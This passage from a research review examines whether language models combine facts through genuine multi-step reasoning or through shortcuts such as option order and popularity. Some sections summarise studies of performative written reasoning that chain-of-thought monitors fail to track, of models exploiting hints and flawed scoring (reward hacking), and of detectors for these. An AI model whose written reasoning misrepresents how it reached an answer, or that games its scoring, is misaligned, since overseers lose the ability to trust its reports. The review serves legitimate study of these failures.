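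*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a model's ability to combine facts depends on what it saw in pretraining. The researchers controlled which people appeared in pretraining text that combined facts, such as a sentence saying when someone's closest friend was born. The models went on to answer new combined questions about these people, but never about people who had appeared only in single facts, even though they recalled single facts with 97% accuracy. The researchers tried nine ways of rewriting the training text, and none changed this.

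So tests with invented facts may understate what models can do with real ones. A real person or country has usually appeared in many kinds of text, including text that combines facts about it, while an invented one has appeared only in the sentences the researchers wrote. But if a model can combine facts only about things it has seen in combined contexts, its ability is narrower than you would expect from a high score on famous people and countries. A person who learns that Russ is married to Hay, and that Hay was born in Showing, can work out where Russ's spouse was born without any practice with either name.

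### Looking for the bridge entity inside the model

If a model reasons through a bridge entity, its hidden states should contain information about that entity. Researchers often test for this with Patchscopes. They copy a hidden state from the model while it processes the question, insert it into a second prompt that asks for a description, and see what the model writes. If a state from the question about *Imagine* leads the model to write about John Lennon, the state contained information about him.

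*Opening the Black Box* reports that Yang and colleagues found such traces more often when models were combining facts than when they were using shortcuts. The survey also describes experiments by Biran and colleagues in which early layers identified the bridge entity and later layers used it to find the answer. Some failures occurred because the model identified the bridge entity too late. A model processes its layers in a fixed order, so if it finds Lennon only in layer 20 and his marriage is stored in earlier layers, it can no longer look up his wife. Biran and colleagues corrected some of the wrong answers by copying states from later layers back into earlier ones, which let the model try again to look up the second fact.

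A trace of the bridge entity doesn't prove that the model used it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises several studies in which models found the right bridge entity but their higher layers often didn't use it. The model could then answer through a direct link from question to answer, and a researcher who looked only for the trace would mistake this for reasoning.

Balesni and colleagues tested whether their models failed to combine invented facts because the facts were stored in the wrong order across layers. If facts were stored at random depths, the first would come before the second about half the time, so a model limited only by order should still be about 50% accurate. They nevertheless forced the right order by training only the lower layers on the first facts and only the middle layers on the second, which made almost no difference. In another experiment, they rewarded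 the model during training for representing the bridge entity partway through its layers. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

A looped transformer avoids the problem of order because it passes its hidden states through the same layers more than once. A bridge entity that emerges late in the first pass is then available from the start of the second. GPT-6 Astra has this design, which may partly explain its success on long chains, though it also differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in other ways.

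Looping isn't enough by itself. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained small models on artificial facts and tested them on questions whose bridge entity had appeared in no two-step training example. An ordinary transformer and an ordinary looped one both answered almost none of them. The researchers then designed three looped models that convert the bridge entity, between passes, into the form in which a word normally enters the model. Two of the three answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers, which fits the suggestion that the output and input forms of a bridge entity don't match. When the researchers trained such a model to predict every word, as developers do with real language models, its accuracy rose and then declined, although it still recalled both facts.

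The idea of tidy stages comes mainly from questions with two steps. Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes to study GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps, from the MQuAKE dataset. They recorded the earliest layer at which they could read each item at the end of the subject's name and at the last word of the question. The table shows averages for the questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the percentage it answered correctly among the questions for which it could recall every fact.

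| Steps | First bridge entity readable (layer, at subject) | Final answer readable (layer, at last word) | Correct, if all facts known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 59 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 41 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 41 |

When a question takes two steps, the bridge entity appears well before the answer, as the staged account predicts, but when it takes four, the answer appears first. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They propose that the last words of a question can trigger recall of likely answers before the model has worked through the chain, and that attention in later layers then selects from what the model has recalled. In their account, a shortcut occurs when the model relies directly on an answer recalled this early.

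The last column is also hard to reconcile with step-by-step reasoning. Each additional step is another chance to fail, so accuracy should be lower with four steps than with three, but Llama 3 8B did equally well on both. Liu and colleagues didn't filter the questions for direct links, so many of the four-step answers may have been easy to guess. The four-step questions may also involve better-known facts. GPT-J's accuracy did fall, from 27% with three steps to 19% with four, and in that model, on average, the first bridge entity was still readable before the answer.

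An early answer in the hidden states may also have little influence on what the model finally writes. To test this, Liu and colleagues disrupted individual states and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the last few words had a larger effect than disrupting them at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, where the inversion was clearer, the same disruption had a much smaller effect. The order in which items become readable therefore does not reliably show which ones the model uses, and neither the staged account nor the inversion is enough by itself to tell whether a particular answer came from reasoning. Both models are small and several years old, and neither is a looped transformer, so newer models may combine facts differently.

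## Do larger models and written reasoning remove shortcuts?

Larger language models rely less on surface cues when they answer factual questions, and writing out reasoning first reduces this reliance further. The most detailed evidence comes from Lehmann and colleagues, who studied ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and also asked separately for each river's length. If a model gives lengths of 6,650 km for the Nile and 2,850 km for the Danube but picks the Danube as longer, it didn't use the numbers it had to answer the question.

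### Comparing two things by size

The questions covered ten attributes: atomic numbers of elements, heights of buildings and mountains, populations of cities and countries, hotness of peppers, social media followings of famous people, lengths of rivers, capacities of stadiums and enrolments of universities. For most attributes, the researchers took about 1,000 of the most viewed examples from Wikidata. Few web pages compare any given pair, so a model can rarely answer by repeating a sentence it has seen.

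Each pair appeared in 12 prompts. Three wordings asked for the larger item and three for the smaller, and each wording named the two items in both orders. Another three wordings asked for each item's number, and the researchers kept the reply in which the model was most confident.

In general, the models would have done substantially better by ranking the items by their own numbers than they did by choosing directly. The smallest models' choices were barely better than chance. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B had better numbers than some much larger models but made worse choices, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain their errors. However, when a reply contained several numbers, the researchers' program kept the one closest to the truth. They did this to avoid mistaking a date for a population, but it may also have made some poor answers look better than they were.

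### Separating the cues

Surface cues often point to the right answer. In this data, the more popular of two countries also has more people in 68% of pairs. (For elements the figure is only 24%, because light elements such as carbon and oxygen are the familiar ones.)

To separate the cues from knowledge, Lehmann and colleagues described each question by four yes-or-no features:

- Popularity: the larger item has more page views.
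- Order: the prompt names the larger item first.
- Co-occurrence: the larger item has the stronger association with words such as "longest", as opposed to "shortest".
- Internal numbers: the model's own numbers put the two items in the right order.

These features have 16 possible combinations. The researchers counted the questions in the rarest combination and drew the same number at random from each of the others. In this sample, each feature is true for half of the questions, whatever the values of the other three. If a model does better when the larger item is popular, the difference can't be due to order, co-occurrence or the accuracy of the model's numbers.

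Two of the measurements are rough, which probably makes both cues look weaker than they are. The co-occurrence feature comes from word embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise which words a word tends to appear near, rather than from counts in the models' training text. Page views are an imperfect measure of how often something appears in that text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that for obscure names, page views had an average correlation of only about 0.10 with appearances in the training text.

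The effect of each feature is a risk ratio:

RR = P(correct | feature is true) ÷ P(correct | feature is false)

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about rivers, and the longer river comes first in half of them. The model gets 400 of those 500 right, but only 250 of the 500 where the longer river comes second. The risk ratio for order is 0.80 ÷ 0.50 = 1.6, so the model is 1.6 times as likely to be right when the longer river comes first. A ratio of 1 would mean that order made no difference. Since some models favour the second item, the researchers report the ratio or its inverse, whichever is larger.

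Order was the strongest cue in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3 1.7B. In most of the small and medium-sized models, it mattered more than whether the model's own numbers were right. Popularity and co-occurrence had effects at every size, with ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for co-occurrence. The ratio for the model's own numbers rose with size, to around 1.5 in the largest models.

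The evidence is strongest for order because the researchers controlled it. Popularity and co-occurrence are properties of the items, so some unmeasured difference between famous and obscure items could explain their effects. The researchers calculated that a hidden factor could account for these two effects if it had risk ratios of only about 1.1 to 1.6 with both the cue and correct answers. To explain the order effect in Qwen3 1.7B, a hidden factor would need ratios of 3.28.

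The trend with size should also be interpreted with care, because the ratios depend on starting accuracy. A gain of 20 percentage points gives a ratio of 1.4 if accuracy starts at 50%, but 1.25 if it starts at 80%. Lehmann and colleagues warn against comparing ratios between models for this reason, but they make such a comparison when they state that internal numbers matter more in larger models. They also have evidence that doesn't depend on the ratios.

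### Numbers or cues?

For each language model, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, to predict which item the model would choose. The formula used only the items' popularity and their association with words for large size, and it could also learn a general preference for the first or second item. Its predictions were right for 59% to 70% of choices on average, depending on the language model. The researchers then compared each choice with this prediction and with the model's own numbers:

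| Choice agrees with the model's numbers | Choice agrees with the cues | Likely basis of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Numbers |
| Yes | Yes | Either |
| No | Yes | Cues |
| No | No | Chance or some other cue |

When the numbers and the cues pointed to different answers, the smallest models more often followed the cues, and the larger models more often followed the numbers. Choices that followed the numbers were usually right, and those that followed the cues were usually wrong.

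When a model's choice matched both the numbers and the formula's prediction, the researchers swapped the order of the items and asked again. In almost every model, about 30% of these choices stayed the same even though the formula now predicted the other item, which suggests that the model had based them on the numbers. OLMo 2 7B was especially likely to change its answer when the order changed.

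The comparison somewhat favors the cue formula, because the researchers fitted it to each model's choices but assumed that a model using its numbers would always pick the item with the larger number. A formula fitted to the numbers might have predicted more of the choices.

Larger models also seemed to use their numerical estimates mainly when these were a good guide. They tended to follow the estimates when the two were far apart, accurate and varied little between wordings. Lehmann and colleagues measured this with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. For the gap between a model's two estimates, d rose from about 0.04 in a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.79 in a 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers conclude that larger models are better at choosing when to rely on their knowledge, and that this explains why they beat smaller models whose estimates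 are just as good.

This is only a correlation, and a simpler process could produce it. A model might always add up everything that favours each item, including its size, fame and position. A large difference in size would outweigh the other factors and a small one wouldn't, so the results would look the same even if the model never switched between strategies. Changing a number stored inside the model and checking whether its comparisons change would be more informative, and the researchers suggest this as future work.

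### What written reasoning changes

The researchers also let the three Qwen3 models write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and agreement with the models' own numbers rose by almost as much. In the balanced sample, all three cues became negligible for the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, popularity and co-occurrence mattered about as much as before, while order had less influence but was still decisive.

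The models' choices disagreed with their numbers more often than would be expected if they had simply written down both numbers and compared them. When the researchers read a sample of the reasoning, many models' answers seemed to come first, with numbers added afterward to justify them. For example, Qwen3 32B was asked whether the Breg or the Krka was the shorter river. It wrote that the Krka was a bit longer, and only then estimated the lengths at 70 km for the Krka and 30 km for the Breg. When asked for the lengths directly, it had given 76 km for the Krka and 120 km for the Breg, which would have led to the wrong answer.

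The true lengths are 73 km and 49 km, so the early answer was right. The model may have relied on a cue, or it may have known the rivers' relative lengths better than its direct estimates suggest. The researchers don't report how often answers came before numbers, and the order of the written text doesn't show when the model settled on its answer.

### When does a model settle on its answer?

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the answer inside the model while it was still reasoning. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that need more working out. At successive points in the written reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

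- A probe, a small classifier trained for this purpose, read the model's internal states.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately.
- A monitor, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and reported which answer it had reached, if any.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, but the monitor could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident of the final answer throughout. In one of these, about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

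On MMLU-Redux, the probe could also predict DeepSeek-R1's answers earlier than those of four smaller models derived from it. As models grow, their written steps may therefore become a poorer guide to how they answer recall questions, even if their answers improve.

An early answer is not necessarily a shortcut, because a model can also recall a stored fact without any reasoning.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, nevertheless use early confidence to detect shortcuts in mathematics and coding problems. They gave three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters an easy way to get credit without solving the problem. In the mathematics experiments, these were:

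- a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by the answer
- a hidden pattern in training, where each question's index number was also its answer
- a flaw in the scoring during training, which accepted any number divisible by 5

In tests with a hint or hidden pattern, a response counted as a shortcut if the model was right with this help and wrong without it. In tests with flawed scoring, an answer counted as a shortcut if it passed only because of the flaw.

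Their method interrupts the model after each step, forces it to begin an answer, and measures how concentrated its probabilities for the next token are:

C = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and values of C closer to zero mean more confidence. If the model gives one token a probability of 97% and three others 1% each, C is about −0.17. If it gives all four 25%, C is about −1.39. The method combines the values of C from all the steps, so a response scores high if the model was confident early.

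The researchers measured how often the method scored a shortcut response higher than an ordinary one, with both chosen at random. Guessing would give 50%. For Qwen2.5 3B, the method reached 78% on mathematics with the stated hint, 87% with the hidden pattern and over 90% with the flawed scoring. On coding problems, it reached 64% to 77%. The method beat GPT-4o, which looked for shortcuts by reading the written reasoning.

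The method works because the mathematics problems were hard, so a model had little chance of knowing the answer before working it out. On a question about a single fact, recall and a shortcut can both produce confidence immediately, so early confidence does not distinguish them. Two-step questions have a similar problem, because models that can combine facts without writing would also be confident early. Zhang and colleagues did not test factual questions, and their method would probably flag many correct answers that came from recall.

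### Making the answer depend on the steps

Another approach is to prevent the model from going straight from question to answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, hide the question in order to change how a model answers, not to test whether it can guess. They first trained models on four kinds of example:

- ordinary questions with correct reasoning and answers
- the same questions with reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, which the model must then give
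- questions with a misleading hint, followed by correct reasoning and the right answer
- correct reasoning and answers with the question removed

After the model has written its reasoning, the researchers block it from attending to the question while it answers. It can still attend to its reasoning and, in multiple-choice tests, the options.

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The table gives results in percent for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy, a school science test. The third column gives the results when the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots, so a higher figure means the answer depended more on the reasoning. The last column gives the results when they changed the question but kept the reasoning, so a lower figure is better.

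| Version | Accuracy | Answer changed without the reasoning | Answer changed with a new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2 | 4.2 | 35.8 |
| Training only | 94.6 | 7.8 | 23.0 |
| Blocked attention only | 93.4 | 61.0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 94.4 | 63.6 | 0.2 |

The original model's answer hardly ever depended on its reasoning, which is unsurprising on an easy test. Nearly all of the improvement came from blocking attention, and training on questions with parts removed or altered made little difference by itself, at least on this measure.

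The improvement is partly a result of the test's design, since a model with access to neither the question nor the reasoning has little information to base an answer on. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the internal states of the reasoning still contain information from the question. A model could choose an answer early and then write steps that lead to it.

A shortcut can also produce the written reasoning steps. A model might write "Lindgren was born in Sweden" because her name sounds Swedish, and then answer "Sweden" because it wrote that sentence. The answer would depend entirely on the written reasoning, but that reasoning would still be a guess based on her name.

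### Asking the model where its answer came from

Perhaps the simplest test is to ask a model whether its answer came from a supplied document or from its own knowledge. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how models respond when asked this. It began with 155 facts, such as capitals, authors and chemical symbols, and four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Before each factual question, the model read a single sentence that stated the fact, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. After reading "The capital of France is Tokyo", the model answered "Tokyo" and attributed this to the document. After reading "Snow melted slowly on the hills", it answered "Paris" and attributed this to its own knowledge.

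The researchers tested what these reports depend on. As a model processes text, it stores internal records that it can use, through attention, when processing later words. Removing or replacing the records of the document after the model had answered never changed the report. The researchers then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the records of the question and answer from one run to the other. The report matched the copied records in 100% of cases in all four models. The reports therefore depended on what happened while the model was answering, not on consulting the document again afterward.

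In the two smaller models, they also found a difference between the records of runs with and without a supporting document. Adding or subtracting this difference after the answer reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports. Doing so while the model was answering also switched 51% to 71% of answers from the document to memory and 73% to 85% from memory to the document, even though the instructions favoured the original source.

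None of this shows that the reports are accurate. The researchers kept only runs in which both the answer and the report were as expected, which was at least 92% of runs in nearly every condition. If a document says that Paris is the capital of France, the expected report is "document", but the model may still have answered from memory. Afendulev and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model used a supporting document or only had one.

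The report categories also don't separate recall from shortcuts, because "own knowledge" covers both a stored birthplace and a guess from a Swedish-sounding name. A useful follow-up would ask models whether they recalled or guessed an answer, and compare their reports with the results of tests that change the name.

### Do the strongest models still use these cues?

The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in most of these experiments, so effect sizes measured in a model with 8 billion parameters are poor estimates for the strongest models. However, there is some direct evidence about the effect of order in these models.

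In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the multiple-choice questions of MMLU four times, with the right answer always first, then always second, third and fourth. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions. All models ran with their built-in reasoning modes turned off, and the last column shows the results when the prompt included the instruction "Let's think step by step".

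| Model | Immediate answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B) | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Written steps helped most of the models, but the benefit of size is less clear. When answering immediately, Qwen3 235B was more sensitive to position than Qwen3 8B, and DeepSeek-V4 was more sensitive than the smaller V3.2. Results in English can also be misleading, as GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese questions even with written steps. Li and colleagues got the most even results with DeepSeek-V3.2's built-in reasoning turned on, and they describe such models as almost immune to position bias.

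Other tests of strong models mostly agree. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of 1,037 law school admission questions changed the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 0.1 percentage points each. However, these models scored about 98%, which leaves little room for a cue to affect accuracy. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) also reports that option position had little influence on answers to medical questions, where accuracy was somewhat lower.

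The order of the options can still affect a model's choice when the judgment is difficult. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models compare an original machine-learning research design with a flawed version. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the models most affected by order, and often picked the original in one order but not the other. Even when models chose correctly in both orders, several, including GPT-5.5, were less confident and reasoned for longer if the original came second. The task was judging research, not answering factual questions, but the results fit the pattern in the smaller models, where cues had more influence when the model's own estimates were close together or unreliable.

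There is less evidence about popularity and co-occurrence, though Hu and colleagues found that popularity did not explain recent models' errors about pairs of scientists. A balanced comparison like the one with rivers and countries would be easy to run on the newest models, since it requires only their answers. It would need obscure items, because a strong model will give the correct length for a river as famous as the Nile.

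## What can these tests establish about reasoning?

A test for shortcuts yields a fact about particular answers, for example that a model says "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and still says "Austin" when the city is Oakland. It is a long way from there to a statement about whether the model reasons. Someone who says that a model "takes shortcuts" could mean any of four things, each stronger than the one before:

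- A shortcut is available.
- The model uses it on this question.
- The model uses it in general.
- The model cannot do otherwise.

### What each claim needs

It is easy to show that a shortcut is available. Hiding part of the question can show this, as with Miles Davis and "jazz", but a model may not use a shortcut that is available to it.

To show that the model uses the shortcut, a tester has to ask a new question in which the cue points to a wrong answer, and see whether the model gives that answer. If a model answers "Sweden" for a Minnesotan with a Swedish-sounding name, that is direct evidence of how it handles the question about the Minnesotan, but only indirect evidence of how it handles the same question about Astrid Lindgren, about whom it may have learned much more. Only an intervention inside the model while it answers the original question can give direct evidence about that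 question.

A claim about the model in general requires a sample of questions from a stated population. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar questions, and calls a single failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis". The sample also has to be fairly large, because a model that shows no sign of a shortcut on 30 randomly chosen questions could still be using one on almost 10% of such questions. An average can also hide large differences between types of question, such as the one between capitals and occupations for BERT.

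The hardest claim to support is that a model cannot answer without the shortcut. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) measures "cannot" by the probability that a model solves a task. The task counts as impossible for the model if that probability is close to zero, and as reliably solved if it is above a chosen threshold. This measures what a model does, but a model can have the relevant information and still almost never express it.

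In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open models, and trained a probe to judge from a model's hidden states whether an answer was right. On 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer when the researchers added it to the list. A random ranking would sometimes do the same (about 2% of the time with 50 different wrong answers), so a few of these cases may be luck. In the rest, a test based only on the model's outputs would conclude that the model could not give the right answer, although its hidden states contained information that favoured it.

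### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can compute, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates this with infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer at puppet shows in which objects float without support, so they do expect things to fall. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers never speak English, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words but never mastered the grammar. Signing removed the vocal obstacle, so Nim probably lacked the competence.

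Firestone also discusses a well-known shortcut in image classifiers, which tend to label a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. When researchers trained classifiers on pictures in which texture was useless, the classifiers began to go by shape, so the shortcut no longer looked like a basic limitation. This is good evidence that this kind of network can use shape, but weaker evidence about the original classifiers, because the researchers had to retrain the networks to get the result. A claim that a model "cannot" do something may be about one trained model or about every model with the same design, and the two claims need different tests.

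*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes three obstacles that can hide a language model's competence. First, the task may require a skill unrelated to the one being tested. For example, some models do worse when asked which of two sentences is better English than when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Second, the model may have too little computation for the task, and writing out steps can provide more. Third, one internal process may interfere with another. For example, small networks that had learned a general method for a type of addition kept making errors until their memorised answers faded. The late attention that overrides "not" looks like this kind of interference.

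This can become an excuse, because anyone determined to credit a model with competence can blame each failure on something else, such as the difficulty of the changed question. To guard against this, testers can identify the obstacle, remove it and test again, as the researchers did with Nim. Successes need the same scrutiny, because a model can perform well without competence, as a student who cheats does.

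Mathematics can sometimes prove that a model is unable to do something, which tests cannot do. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that transformers can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, though even this limit disappears once the model is allowed to write out intermediate steps.

### Why passing a test may mean little

A test is informative only if the rival explanations predict different results. Suppose a model has answered a question correctly, and that recall (R) and the subject-object cue (S) are the only possible explanations and are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability of recall after the model passes a test is:

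P(R | pass) = P(pass | R) · P(R) ÷ [P(pass | R) · P(R) + P(pass | S) · P(S)]

The pass rates in this table are invented:

| Test | Passes if recall | Passes if shortcut | Probability of recall after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Change of relation | 85% | 10% | 89% | 14% |

For the paraphrase test, the calculation is 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51%. A pass is almost no evidence of recall, because a model relying on the cue would nearly always pass too. Models that recall the fact fail the change-of-relation test more often than the paraphrase test, but a pass is much stronger evidence of recall because models relying on the cue rarely pass.

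More paraphrases don't help much. Passing ten would raise the probability of recall to 63% if the results were independent, but they aren't, because a cue that still works after one rewording will probably work after the next nine. The probability also depends on the starting odds, so if only 10% of the model's correct answers to such questions come from recall, passing the change-of-relation test raises the probability of recall to only 49%.

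Real pass rates are hard to get because researchers would need to already know how the model reached each answer. They could know this for facts they taught the model themselves or for answers about the invented people used by Saynova and colleagues, but neither is quite like an ordinary fact.

The calculation also leaves out any cue that nobody has thought of. Suppose the starting probabilities are 40% for recall, 40% for the subject-object cue and 20% for an unlisted cue that passes the change of relation 80% of the time. A pass then raises the probability of recall only to 63%, and it raises that of the unlisted cue from 20% to 30%. A person's name can be such a cue. A model that guesses from Lindgren's name that she was born in Sweden will also guess that her native language was Swedish, and both guesses are right. Ruling out the listed cues makes every remaining explanation more likely,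 including unlisted cues. This problem of unobserved confounders applies even to the balanced sample that Lehmann and colleagues used.

### Recall is not reasoning

Even if we knew that the model used no shortcut, it might not have reasoned. *Opening the Black Box* defines multi-step reasoning by its intermediate steps, and naming the capital of Australia requires only a stored fact. Even perfect results on that question would therefore establish only recall.

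Better answers after written steps don't settle whether a model is reasoning either. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original text leading up to it, and as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction (for example, where a band first played, and which band first played there).

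GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps the models find what they have stored. Some of the "encoded" facts may have been good guesses from the passage, which was typically about 100 words long, although the researchers tried to choose facts that were hard to guess. Their interpretation is still more plausible than the idea that the models work out the answers, because questions such as where Oasis played their first show require little reasoning.

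### One answer, several routes

Several routes may also contribute to one answer, so asking whether a model used recall or a shortcut can be the wrong question. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, completes sentences like "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads responded mainly to the subject and boosted things associated with it, such as Rome and Italy. Others responded mainly to the relation and boosted many countries, whatever the subject. The model added these contributions together.

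In an invented example, the subject might give Rome 5 points and Italy 4, while the relation gives Italy and Spain 3 each. Italy wins with 7 points, although neither source alone would have singled it out. The heads that respond to the subject also act when they aren't needed. One favoured "basketball" even for the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

These contributions closely resemble the subject-object and pattern-object cues. If larger models also recall facts this way, a shortcut error may be ordinary recall with one contribution too strong, and there would be little reason to look for a separate shortcut mechanism in every case. However, Chughtai and colleagues also found heads that combine both sources, and early signs that the relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

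A model can also use more than one route to answer a two-step question. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct shortcut. When they suppressed the model's internal features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals.

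So the model did reason through Texas in this example, and a shortcut also supported the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues present such cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not as a measure of how common it is. Their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What would count as reasoning?

People can agree on all these results and still disagree about whether a model reasons. Fierro and colleagues give a similar example for knowledge. Llama 3 8B generated the claims that platypuses are mammals, that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses lay eggs. The model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires a belief to be consistent with all the model's other beliefs. It does know this on a more practical definition, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always a good guide.

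In AI research, "reasoning" often just means any text a model writes before its answer. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) describes how the word came to be used this way. This definition doesn't help here, because a model can arrive at an answer first and then write steps that lead to it.

A better candidate criterion is that a model reasons if its answers stay correct when the wording, the subject and the relation vary, including in new combinations. We judge people this way too, since we give students credit for solving unfamiliar problems and don't need to inspect their neurons first. The criterion also works for closed models, and it doesn't require models to think like people. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model with a strange but general method of addition can add, whereas one with a giant table of memorised sums can't, because the table is useless for a new sum. However,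 every set of tests is finite, so a large enough table could pass it.

Others look for a particular internal process. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) points out that models with similar accuracy may work very differently inside. Two processes can agree on every question in a test and disagree on the next one, and knowing the process is the best way to predict when. Many philosophers and computer scientists also think that knowledge depends on how a belief was formed. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly from these two fields, about five definitions of knowledge. One required a belief to come from an intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth, and 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with it. Fierro and colleagues regard hiding part of the question as a partial test of whether a model meets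 this definition, because it removes some lucky guesses, but they think a full test would have to look inside the model.

The obvious difficulty is deciding which processes qualify. If only human ones do, no model could reason, whatever it achieved.

Reasoning can also be seen as a matter of degree, with heuristics as part of it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes language models doing arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual units boost results that fit a simple pattern, such as falling within a certain range. No single unit can add, but together they often produce the right sum, and it is hard to say how many such rules would amount to a method. People rely on heuristics too. The Antikythera chapter *Generality* compares a chatbot's immediate answers to fast, intuitive human thinking and its written steps to slow, deliberate thinking. *Language Models as Models of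 Language* (2024) warns against a double standard that excuses human slips but expects near-perfection from machines.

The weakness of this view is that, without a scale, even answering "Toronto" for the capital of Canada counts as reasoning a little.

For factual questions, behaviour across changes to the input is the most useful of these standards, provided testers report which changes they tried. If reasoning is a matter of degree, it can be measured by how many kinds of change the answers follow. Internal evidence is then useful mainly for predicting how the model will respond to untested changes.

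### A protocol for one question

A good set of tests combines methods that go wrong in different ways. Here is one for the Dallas question, for a model that answers "Austin" without writing any steps:

| Test | Result that fits combining the facts | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for each fact separately | "Texas" and "Austin" | The model may know both facts and not use them |
| Hide the city ("the state containing the city") | No steady preference for "Austin" | The odd wording may block a guess |
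| Change the city to Oakland | "Sacramento" | A direct link from Oakland to Sacramento also passes |
| Ask for the largest city in the state containing Dallas | "Houston" | The model may not know the new fact |
| Replace Texas with California inside the model | "Sacramento" | The California features may favour "Sacramento" by themselves |

The tester should also ask separately for the facts that the changed questions require, to rule out ignorance. The question about the largest city is probably the most informative behavioural test, because a model with a direct link from Dallas to Austin should keep answering "Austin".

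The results support different conclusions:

| Pattern of results | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| The model lacks one of the two original facts | It probably reached "Austin" some other way |
| It says "Austin" with the city hidden, but follows both changes to the question | A shortcut is available, with no sign that the model depends on it |
| It knows all the facts, but says "Austin" for Oakland or for the largest city | A shortcut decided the changed question and probably contributed to the original answer |
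| It follows both changes and doesn't guess "Austin" with the city hidden | The tested cues are unlikely to explain the answer, but a collection of direct links still could |
| The same, and the internal replacement produces "Sacramento" | The model probably combined the facts through Texas, at least in part |
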